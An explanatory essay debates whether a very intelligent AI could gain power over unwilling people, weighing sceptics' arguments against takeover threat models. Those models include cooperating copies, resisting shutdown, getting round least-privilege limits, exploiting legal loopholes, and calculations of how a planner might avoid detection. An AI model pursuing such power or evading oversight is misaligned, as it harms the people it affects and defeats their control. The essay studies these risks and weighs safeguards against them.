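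Fiction might help explain why people fear an AI with aims of its own even though they have never encountered one, because a film can give the machine a voice and a motive for revenge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing AI in human terms may make such imagined minds vivid, but says researchers still need to test how much this contributes to fear.

### Using AI and trusting the people who make it

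In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI every week were afraid of it harming the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it. This difference is consistent with the idea that unfamiliarity makes people afraid, but it doesn't show that using AI reduces fear.

To begin with, the difference could be due to chance. The survey's margin of error was 3.79 points for the whole sample. If weekly users and non-users each made up a third of the sample, the margin for each group would be √3 times as large, and comparing two groups would multiply it by √2:

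3.79 × √3 × √2 ≈ 9.3 points

The difference is 9 points, so on that assumption it falls just inside the margin. With larger groups it would fall outside.

Even a real difference could arise because fear keeps people from using AI. Suppose 505 out of 1,000 people are afraid of what AI will do to politics. Using AI has no effect on anyone's fear, but the fearful are a little less keen to try it. If 230 of the fearful and 270 of the others use AI every week, and everyone else never uses it, then 46% of the 500 users are afraid (230 people), compared with 55% of the 500 non-users (275 people). These are exactly Chapman's percentages.

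Users and non-users may also differ in other ways that affect fear. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they had used a chatbot. It was also related to their trust in science, their age group and other personal characteristics, and whether they preferred caution or unrestricted innovation. Someone who favours innovation may be both quicker to try a chatbot and less worried about AI. To separate these influences, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a reason to use AI for several months, then compare how afraid the two halves were.

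Using AI may not do much to reassure people. Most American adults under 30 use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center, yet the share of that age group who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. They were as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as that chatbots helped it. Their concern might have risen even more without this experience.

Trust could affect people's fear of AI more than use does, because few people can check for themselves whether an AI system is safe, so they have to rely on what others tell them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but were not sharply divided over AI itself.

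Trust in scientists is different from trust in AI companies. Ruth might believe what a university researcher tells her about AI and still expect a company to release a product too early because a competitor is about to. She would then fear the company's decisions. Like Chapman's figures on use, a survey that found more fear among people who distrust AI companies would not show which caused the other, since people who already fear AI may distrust its makers for that reason.

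### Why concern rose in 2023

Pew has asked Americans about their feelings toward AI six times since 2021, so its figures show when opinion changed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives these percentages:

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
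| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. The wording of the question changed after 2021 but not during those months, so that change can't explain the jump. The share of people with mixed feelings fell the most, by 10 points.

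ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks when Pew ran its December 2022 survey. Over the following months, many people tried it, the media covered it heavily, and experts warned about extinction. Any of these could have raised concern, but because they happened over the same period, we can't tell from Pew's figures how much each contributed. The timing counts against explanations that rely only on slow changes, such as a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

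Overall concern about AI stayed level between 2023 and 2026 even though AI systems improved enormously, which is harder to explain if people become more concerned as AI becomes more capable. The survey question may be part of the reason, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. On another Pew question, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

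Although the total held steady, concern also moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points, from 59% to 47%, among those aged 50 to 64. The other two age groups changed by 3 points or less. An explanation that applies equally to everyone, such as dread of a new technology, doesn't account for these differences. Worry about work might explain some of the rise among adults under 30, since the share of them who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that expectation also became slightly more common among people aged 50 to 64, whose overall concern fell.

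Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June 2026, before the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The 52% therefore can't include any reaction to that news, but later polls that ask the same question can be compared with it.

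## The case that intelligence does not give power over people

Some people believe that a very intelligent machine could make people obey it just by communicating with them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that a superintelligence would know exactly which words move us, so merely letting it send emails "gives it vast power over the world".

The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that hackers and scammers already steal huge sums, and carry out extortion, bribery and blackmail, entirely over the internet. Adam Elkus repeats Ord's point in his New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023) before attacking the larger conclusion that intelligence gives power over people. Sceptics doubt that intelligence alone could take an agent from robbing some people to controlling many. They have four different reasons, and answering one may not answer the others.

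### Authority and trust

Patel points out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Few people would claim, for example, that physicists hold the most power. Patel guesses that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

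Patel thinks power mostly comes from having enough authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. A president is as clever the day after his term ends as he was on its last day, but the army no longer takes his orders. Patel also thinks we have drawn the wrong lesson from strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy, because they reward reasoning and little else. Ruth can refuse to deal with the brilliant stranger by shutting the door, but a Go player has to recognise his opponent's stones.

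A clever person's ideas can also give power to others. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a similar point about AI by comparing a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean because he can buy a share of what millions of other people have discovered and built.

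On this account, an AI twice as clever as any person would have the same technology as we do, though it could buy a larger share of it if anyone paid it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI's earnings might well go to its owner, and the AI would have no vote, property or official position unless people decided to grant them.

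All this shows that intelligence is not the only cause of power, but it could still be an important one. Suppose a country chose its leader by adding up marks out of ten for intelligence, allies and ambition. A physicist with 10, 2 and 3 would score 15. A politician with 7, 9 and 9 would score 25 and win, so the most powerful person wouldn't be the most intelligent. But a rival politician with 6, 9 and 9 would score 24 and lose to the first only because of lower intelligence. Patel's examples fit a world like this as well as they fit one in which intelligence hardly matters.

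Grace also thinks AI systems may be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with each other. If power comes from sharing knowledge and working together, those abilities could matter more than being cleverer than any one person.

Authority is also only one kind of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists five: economic, physical and authoritative power, power over knowledge, and power over the stories a society tells. It argues that AI's power so far is most obvious in knowledge and stories. Control of knowledge can lead to other kinds of power, for example when whoever holds the data influences which evidence a government considers. But each kind works through institutions, such as banks, universities and the media, which is close to Patel's point about authority.

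Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a successful politician's skills and drive, but he doubts that training AI to write code will give it those skills, or that a single AI will outthink everyone else. He does expect automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary business. Such a firm could take Ruth's customers by charging less. She could easily lose more than $500 in sales without ever having to hand over $500 against her will.

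### Plans that depend on other people

Suppose the stranger gives up on Ruth's door and makes a plan that needs other people's help. Elkus argues that clever plans usually go wrong at this point. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe the obstacles that get in the way of anything people try to do. Information turns out to be wrong, equipment breaks and, above all, other people have plans of their own.

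Elkus's main case is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely in secret with a small group of strongmen, and sidelined his policy and military advisers. He needed Russian agents in Ukraine to find out who would resist, recruit collaborators and stir up unrest. According to Elkus, the informants misled the spies, who misled senior officers, who misled Putin, because nobody had the power to contradict him. Putin badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus also blames poor military planning and bad luck.

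Putin had an army and a state, but he still couldn't get reliable information from people who worked for him. An AI without a body would depend on people even more, since it would need them for every physical act. Elkus complains that in stories about AI taking over, people run into friction but the machine never does. Yet people often trick machines. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to raise fares, and much of the internet's advertising traffic comes from fake users. People would also try to trick an AI that set out to cheat them, and some would use AI to do it.

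In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticize writers who describe advanced AI as a solvent for human institutions. Elkus would prefer a comedy in which the machine first simulates its conquest. Hucksters swindle it, and elderly neighbours block its attempts to buy property. It decides to start with something easier and buy a social media company, but that goes badly too.

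Small chances of failure add up when a plan depends on many people. If one needs 20 people to do their parts, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Elkus nevertheless says his objections don't "decisively refute" the disaster scenarios. One reason is that a planner can allow for failure. If a second person stands by for each of the 20 parts, a part fails only when both people fail, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole plan then works with a probability of 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. Armies, companies and criminal gangs get results from unreliable people by checking up on them and having replacements ready.

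This calculation assumes that people fail independently and that nobody who drops out warns the police. Putin's informants failed together because they all had the same reason to please him, so asking a second one would probably have produced the same answer. A better planner might have noticed this and looked for a source with nothing to gain from flattery, but a ruler who punishes bad news will have few such sources, however clever he is.

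Friction also hinders whoever is trying to stop the plan. Elkus mentions that American public health authorities failed to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, despite the expertise available to them. He takes this as a sign of how hard it would be for a machine to steer the public. A government that needed millions of people to stop using a dangerous AI system could meet the same resistance.

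A failed plan can also do terrible harm. Putin didn't get the victory he had planned, but his invasion devastated much of Ukraine. Ruling people against their will requires some cooperation from them every day, while destruction requires very little, as in Schelling's example of the delinquent with matches. Friction is therefore better evidence against an AI governing the world than against an AI causing a disaster.

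Some friction may be impossible to remove by thinking. Grace notes that chaotic systems limit prediction, so AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit that chance allows. If they are right, a superintelligence would be nearly as unsure of an election result as a good campaign manager. It could still gain an advantage by preparing more thoroughly for both outcomes.

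### Not wanting power, and not being able to get it

An AI that doesn't want Ruth's money will leave it alone even if it could easily take it. An AI that wants the money but can't reach it will leave it alone only until it finds a way in. People often offer these two reassurances together, but each needs a separate answer.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. He says we associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because evolution happened to give human beings both, and that engineers could build an intelligent AI that has no such wish.

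The programmer Maciej Cegłowski says in the Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016) that the smartest person he ever met was his roommate, who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises the talk.

But an AI could seek power without any wish to dominate, because power is useful for almost every other goal. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to keep it from the other.

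She also explains why this reply is limited. She writes that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no resources or effort, but she never considers it because it would take an absurd amount of both. An AI would have more reason to seek power if it could get power easily. So whether an AI would want power depends partly on whether it could get it, and Pinker's argument alone can't settle the question.

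People can also supply the motive. If an AI agent empties Ruth's account because a thief told it to, she loses her money even though the agent has no desires of its own.

Cegłowski uses examples with animals to argue that intelligence does not guarantee the ability to make others comply. If the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted his cat in its carrier and the cat didn't want to go, he could have devoted his career to cats and still not persuaded it. Cegłowski defends the choice of Hawking, who was severely disabled, by arguing that an AI on a server would also start without a body. His next example is Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with genius, and the cat might do well in the fight. Even organised groups can fail, as Australian soldiers did in the 1930s when they set out to kill emus with machine guns and the birds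 scattered and got away.

But people get cats into carriers every day. They put food inside, or leave the carrier open for a week until the cat starts sleeping in it. The owner works out what the cat wants and arranges things accordingly, without having to persuade or fight it. Several methods that work on people, such as false invoices and threats of lawsuits, don't work on cats. Ruth is vulnerable to all of them, and running away, which is how the emus survived, would not protect her savings in the bank. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing also has a great deal of evidence about how people like her behave.

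The cats do support the narrower claim that understanding alone does not give control. The owner also needs her hands, a carrier and a cupboard full of food. An AI that understood Ruth perfectly would likewise need at least a way to reach her, and for most purposes much more.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to use this need for means to keep AI under control. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, which is broader than power over people. They credit knowledge and technology for making humans far more powerful than their distant ancestors, who were biologically almost the same. The worry about AI, as they describe it, is that growing capability will bring it power, and that people will then lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can stop a capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI wouldn't act against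 people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing and concentrate on preventing AI from gaining power.

They take many of their methods from engineering and computer security. One is "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. If Ruth's bookkeeping AI can read her accounts but can't make payments, it can't send anyone $500, however good it is at bookkeeping. Other methods include automatic cut-offs, audits and making actions reversible. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more responsibility.

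However, these methods work only as long as people keep using them. Ruth may get tired of approving every bill and let the AI pay them without asking her. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that letting AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish will be an "ever-present temptation", though they think the risks will deter people. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would be left for human brains to do if AI took over most of a chief executive's decisions. The executive would still have formal authority, but the AI would decide how to use it.

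Slow adoption doesn't remove this problem. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where safety is at stake, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using such points to understate AI's impact. If Ruth waits ten years before giving her bookkeeping AI control of her bank account, she only delays its control over her money.

Least privilege also depends on the AI being unable to get around its restrictions. An AI that was good at finding faults in software might break into the payment system or persuade Ruth to let it in. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI to find and fix the same faults first, and that developers can examine a system's inner workings for signs of deception. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If that prediction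 is wrong, restrictions that Ruth can lift will protect her much less. Their analysis leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover a system that a government has armed.

### Competing advisers and the threat of punishment

Ruth doesn't have to outwit a clever stranger by herself. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson points out that the teams behind advertisements and video games have outmatched individuals for decades. He argues that if anything saves people, it is that they hear from many competing persuaders and can ask others they trust whom to believe. Hanson thinks people can do the same with AI. When one company's AI sends Ruth an invoice, she can have another company's AI check it.

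Suppose each adviser misses a fake invoice one time in five. If Ruth asks three advisers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, they will all miss it one time in five, so asking three is no better than asking one.

Advisers can also share an interest. If the company that sent the invoice owns all three, they may spot the fake and keep quiet. A reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of near-identical copies of an AI pursuing the same goals. Playing those copies off against each other would give Ruth little protection. The number of advisers she can choose from matters less than how different they are and who benefits from their advice.

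Hanson also relies on the law. Some people worry that AI would lack the altruism that stops humans from robbing each other. He replies that economists don't see altruism as the main reason people obey the law. Working adults could band together, kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks the main deterrents are fear of punishment, fear of disapproval and the risk that another group might then do the same to them. An AI without a conscience could obey the law for the same reasons.

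Legal deterrence works only if someone can detect the crime, trace it and impose a penalty that matters to whoever committed it. Say an AI could steal $500 from Ruth and would lose $10,000 if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, theft costs it $1,000 on average and isn't worth it. If it is clever enough to cut that chance to 2%, the average cost falls to $200 and theft pays. A fine would also do little to deter a system that owns nothing, so the law would have to penalise its owner instead. Hanson expects the organisations that supply AI to test and monitor it because they are liable for the damage it does.

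Hanson admits that monitoring has limits. When owners can't see exactly what a manager is doing, the manager can use the job for his own benefit, and economists call the gains "agency rents". An AI whose owner couldn't follow its work would have the same opportunity. Some people fear that these gains would grow as AI became more intelligent than its owners, but he says research on agency rents so far doesn't support this. That isn't very reassuring, because nobody has been able to study a manager far more intelligent than any human.

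Hanson also accepts that a coalition of AI systems and human allies might seize other people's property if it thought that, for a while, it had enough force to do so. The threat of punishment can't deter a group that expects to be stronger than the police.

Intelligence also matters a good deal in his own argument. Competing advisers protect Ruth because they are good at spotting tricks she would miss. If skill helps so much in defending the money, it presumably helps at least somewhat in trying to get it.

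### Not sufficient, but possibly useful

These arguments show that intelligence is not enough to give an agent power over people. An agent can be cleverer than everyone around it and still have no power over them if it has no authority, trust, force, money or access. Trevithick died poor despite his steam engine, and the stranger at Ruth's door, though brilliant, has not got inside.

Intelligence may still be necessary for power or useful for getting it, and an intelligent agent could perhaps acquire the things it lacks. Ruth's tax official may hold power without exceptional intelligence, but intelligence might greatly help someone get the official's job. Grace lists many gaps in the case that AI threatens humanity's existence. She still calls the risk a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

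## The case that a better planner can use human institutions

Ruth rents the building her shop is in. An investor she has never met buys it, and when her lease runs out he raises the rent by $500 a month. She pays because moving would cost her far more. The investor only needed enough money to buy the building. He didn't have to deceive her or win an argument with her. He didn't threaten her either, if the baseline is what she was entitled to, because she had no right to the old rent once the lease had ended.

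People who think intelligence can bring power over the unwilling often have in mind an agent that works through existing institutions. Banks move money for anyone who can give valid instructions, firms put people to work for anyone who pays, and courts enforce contracts even for people the judge dislikes. On this view, an agent that meets these institutions' rules doesn't have to overpower Ruth or change her mind, and the brilliant stranger was wrong to approach her directly.

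The people who do an institution's work don't need to share its purpose. Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a company that makes car batteries. The inventor believes in technology, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Someone who wanted batteries for a purpose they would all hate could get their help just by placing an order.

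### From skill to money to other people's work

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) answers an objection much like the sceptics'. The objection is that humans control lions, but lions would tear apart a person who was alone and had no tools, however clever, so a single superintelligence should do no better among humans. Alexander replies that it would have all of human civilisation and technology to use. Patel's and Grace's point about cooperation then supports the opposite conclusion, since such an agent would be much better placed than a genius in the Stone Age.

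Alexander's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person who posted the design for the digital currency Bitcoin to an internet forum. Nakamoto kept a supply of the currency, which became worth billions of dollars once other people started using it. Nobody had to know or obey Nakamoto. Alexander treats this fortune as the least we should expect from a superintelligent programmer with internet access.

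That goes too far, because many people have posted clever designs to forums and most didn't become billionaires. If 10,000 equally skilled programmers tried and only Nakamoto succeeded, the next would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. A superintelligence might be much better at choosing what to design, but a sceptic would deny that anyone can choose that well when success depends on what millions of strangers decide to use.

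In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would especially help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the sixth chapter. They are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI that was strong in one could use it to acquire others. For example, one contributor to the group's discussion suggests that plenty of money and an ordinary human level of persuasion could substitute for superhuman persuasion. An agent that could never persuade Ruth to give it $500 might hire a good saleswoman to do it.

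Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers", but only if they substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined. An AI with the economic superpower would be better at making money than everyone else put together. Such an AI would be powerful by definition, so a sceptic can accept that it would be powerful and still doubt that any AI will get so far ahead. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book's argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on earth. Most of the sceptics in the last section would dispute the claim about physical means.

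Money can buy physical means, including other people's labor. Employees can currently refuse an order or quit, but AI may weaken that limit. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will buy results much more easily once AI can replace workers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) *Liberty by Design* applies the same reasoning to politics. Companies, governments and armies fail today if enough of their people walk out, and most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. A commander with a fully automated army wouldn't need soldiers' consent. The human commander would hold the power in that example, and an AI would hold it only if it gave the orders.

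An AI agent could spend money without owning any if it had the right to act on someone else's behalf. A pension fund delegates this right to its manager, who directs billions of dollars that belong to other people. The earlier objection that an AI's earnings would go to its owner applies here too, but it doesn't rule out this kind of control.

All this also assumes that an AI could keep using its money even if everyone else wanted to stop it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars trading shares. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets rather than let it dominate them, and would then make people buy shares in person to prove they weren't robots. As Hobbes argued, property depends on a power willing to protect it, and governments could stop protecting the AI's property.

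They would have to act in time, though, and closing the markets would hurt everyone who had savings in them. A third reader was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. The company would also be harder to close, since people can go much longer without buying shares than without food deliveries.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

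Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity even if no single system were cleverer than a person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he defines defeat as AI killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this and asks who would win if they all cooperated against people.

His argument relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run the system for

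10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. So whoever trained it could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

If Karnofsky is right, a superintelligence, unlike von Neumann, could supply most of its own staff, at least for non-physical work. It would then be misleading to imagine it as a single genius.

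These rough numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, though Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run the system is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate without changing the amount of training would give about 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that using the central estimates for both would give more copies than he assumes, because training would also take more computing. Even 30 million skilled workers would be an enormous organisation, so his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. But it requires the first system to be as capable as a human remote worker, which the calculation assumes.

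A large workforce also needs customers. If 300 million new bookkeepers offered their services, none of them could charge what Ruth's bookkeeper charges now. Karnofsky expects the copies to do the work of highly paid people such as scientists, engineers and financial traders, and thinks their economy could become at least as big as the human one. But many of their early customers would be human, and so would their suppliers of chips and electricity.

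Copies also share weaknesses, like Ruth's three advisers, who all ran on one model. A bank that learned to recognise one copy's trick could recognise it from all the others.

A sceptic is most likely to deny the premise that the copies would cooperate against people. Different owners will give them different instructions, and some owners will use AI to watch other AI. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't help if the AI systems all sided with each other, because the outcome would then depend on the AIs' numbers and resources compared with those of humans. That is true, but Hanson expects the systems to compete. He and Karnofsky disagree about what goals the systems will have, which we can't determine from the number of copies.

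Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch the computers off would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very comforting. He expects that by then companies would use AI throughout the economy, perhaps to control robots and weapons, and that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself. He asks readers to imagine a planet with as many people as ours, all highly skilled and all trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Few of us would feel safe just because they couldn't reach us in person. We would lose much more by switching off the AIs than by cutting off that planet, because companies would rely on them for work such as payroll and deliveries.

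He does expect warning signs. But he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. A government that saw a few AI systems misbehave might not know whether these were isolated faults or the start of something larger.

### Rules that work in ways nobody intended

Some institutions give people money, or let them keep it, because of mistakes in their rules. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls exploiting such mistakes "hacking", even when no computer is involved. A hack in his sense follows the rules of a system but defeats their purpose, at the expense of someone else in the system.

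Schneier's main example is tax avoidance. American technology companies combined subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands to move their profits to places with little or no tax, which lawmakers in all three countries had not intended. He cites an estimate that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017. They didn't have to persuade or threaten the government. If the government makes up the difference by raising other taxes, Ruth may get a letter billing her for another $500.

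Tax lawyers already search for loopholes, but they are expensive and have limited time. Schneier expects AI to find loopholes much faster, and perhaps to find thousands of them, wherever many rules interact. He mentions financial markets, legislative processes and elections, as well as tax, in a short introduction to the essay.

Governments can sometimes close a loophole quickly. When a 2017 law limited how much property tax Americans could deduct from their income, some people tried to pay their 2018 property tax early to avoid the limit. Before the year ended, the tax authority ruled that this mostly wasn't allowed. But the same law contained a typing error that left some bereaved military families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but it was still there almost four years later. If a legislature could close 20 loopholes a year and an AI found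 1,000, closing them all would take 50 years.

This step works only if institutions keep following a rule after they see how someone is using it. A sceptic can reply that judges may consider a law's purpose, and banks can turn customers away. Legislatures, unlike Go players, can also change the rules when they are losing. Schneier answers that legislatures change laws too slowly, and he wants laws that governments can correct as readily as companies update software.

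He also expected ambiguity to protect many institutions for a while. To search for hacks, an AI needs rules it can work with, a clear goal and a way to measure its progress. Financial rules meet these conditions best, so he expected the first AI hacks there and thought it would be a long time before AI could invent new ways to exploit a legislature. But he wrote this in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and AI systems have since become far better at reading ambiguous text, so this protection is probably weaker than he thought.

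Schneier expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. A legislator or journalist could have an AI search a tax bill for loopholes before the vote. He admits that finding a loophole doesn't mean anyone will close it, and lobbyists put some there on purpose. Old laws would also stay exposed while the defenders caught up.

Schneier doesn't expect the AI itself to become powerful this way. He says it will find a new tax loophole because some wealthy person wants to pay less tax, so it will mainly give more power to people who already have it. His argument is good support for the claim that skill can extract money from institutions, but it doesn't show that the skilled party gets to keep the money.

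### What happens when people say no

A planner that wants $500, and doesn't care whose, needs only one person to agree. This limits the simplest reply to the whole argument, which is that people can refuse. Ruth can refuse to pay, a bank clerk can refuse to make a transfer and a soldier can refuse to shoot, and the reply may be right about almost anyone the planner approaches.

Suppose each approach succeeds with a probability of *p* = 0.001, so 999 out of 1,000 fail. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

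1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. With 5,000 approaches it is about 99%. A planner that could run millions of copies of itself would have no trouble making that many.

The sceptic's answer is that people who refuse can also raise the alarm. Let *d* be the chance that an approach exposes the planner and ends the whole campaign, perhaps because its owner switches it off. Say *d* = 0.01. Each approach then has three possible results: success (0.1%), exposure (1%) or neither (98.9%). If neither happens, the planner tries again. Only success and exposure end the campaign, so the chance that success comes first is

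*p* / (*p* + *d*) = 0.001 / 0.011 ≈ 0.09

or 9%. Being willing to make 5,000 approaches hardly helps, because the average campaign ends after about 91.

The table shows what happens with other values.

| Chance that an approach succeeds | Chance that it ends the campaign | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 91% |

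Becoming ten times as persuasive helps the planner exactly as much as becoming a tenth as likely to be stopped, so the two sides are arguing about detection and response as much as about persuasion. Experiments on persuasion can help estimate *p*, and records of fraud and break-ins can help estimate *d*, but evidence about one doesn't entitle either side to assume a convenient value for the other.

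For exposure to stop the planner, someone also has to act on it. People who get a suspicious email usually delete it, which leaves the sender no worse off. A bank that keeps quiet about an attempted fraud to protect its reputation makes the next attempt safer for the fraudster. If one approach in 100 is noticed but only one in ten of those leads anyone to stop the campaign, *d* is 0.001 and the planner's chance rises from 9% to 50%.

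With enough copies, the planner could make all 1,000 approaches at once, before anybody had time to raise the alarm. It would then have its 63% chance of at least one success, but it would almost certainly be exposed, since the chance of all 1,000 approaches going undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. It would have to hold on to whatever it had gained while people were looking for it.

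A single success might also be worth only $500, and controlling a company, let alone a country, takes many successes. If a plan needs three successes in a row before anyone exposes it, and the odds stay the same each time, its chance of working falls from one in 11 to one in 1,331. Those who fear AI expect the odds to improve along the way, because the first success pays for better help with the second. Sceptics expect the odds to get worse as victims tell each other what happened. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how fast the planner can act and how readily its victims talk to each other.

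One person's refusal is sometimes enough to stop a planner. If only Ruth knows the combination of her safe, the planner gains nothing from asking 999 of her neighbours. Institutions rely on this protection when they require two particular officers to approve a large payment. If each officer independently has a 0.001 probability of agreeing, the chance that both agree is one in a million. But the institution can replace an officer who keeps refusing, so a planner with influence over appointments could get a different answer without persuading anyone to change their mind.

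### Strategies nobody can foresee

All these calculations are about methods people already know. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent researchers who warn about superintelligence, titled the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI as a "dicey affair". One reason people give is that a superintelligence could find strategies no human would foresee.

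Suppose Ruth, who barely knows the rules of chess, is about to play the world champion. She should expect to lose even though she can't predict his moves. If she could, she would be about as good as he is. So if we can't tell a sceptic exactly how a superintelligence would get the money, that isn't strong evidence that it couldn't.

Machines have already surprised experts in this way. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in the second game it played a move that Schneier says no human would have chosen. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander goes further, saying nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions wondering what humans might be able to do. If the gap between humans and a superintelligence is as large as he suggests, people can't work out *d* for the most dangerous methods, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

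But chess and Go give both players equal forces, and many games reward skill less. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies can draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence. A chess champion who starts without his queen and rooks can lose to a decent club player. So the outcome depends on how much room a situation leaves for skill, and on how large a head start the less skilled side has. A contest over Ruth's bank account may be more like chess than noughts and crosses, but her bank starts with a large advantage.

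The comparison with animals is open to the same doubt. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis accepts that a fairly small increase in brain size came before humanity's enormous gain in power. But a much larger increase before that had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among people to a person among mice, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice. A commenter on the magazine The Argument similarly says that some gaps in intelligence matter a great deal while others just as large don't, so we need a specific argument about AI and humans. Historical cases such as the Spanish conquests can't supply all of it, because both sides were human.

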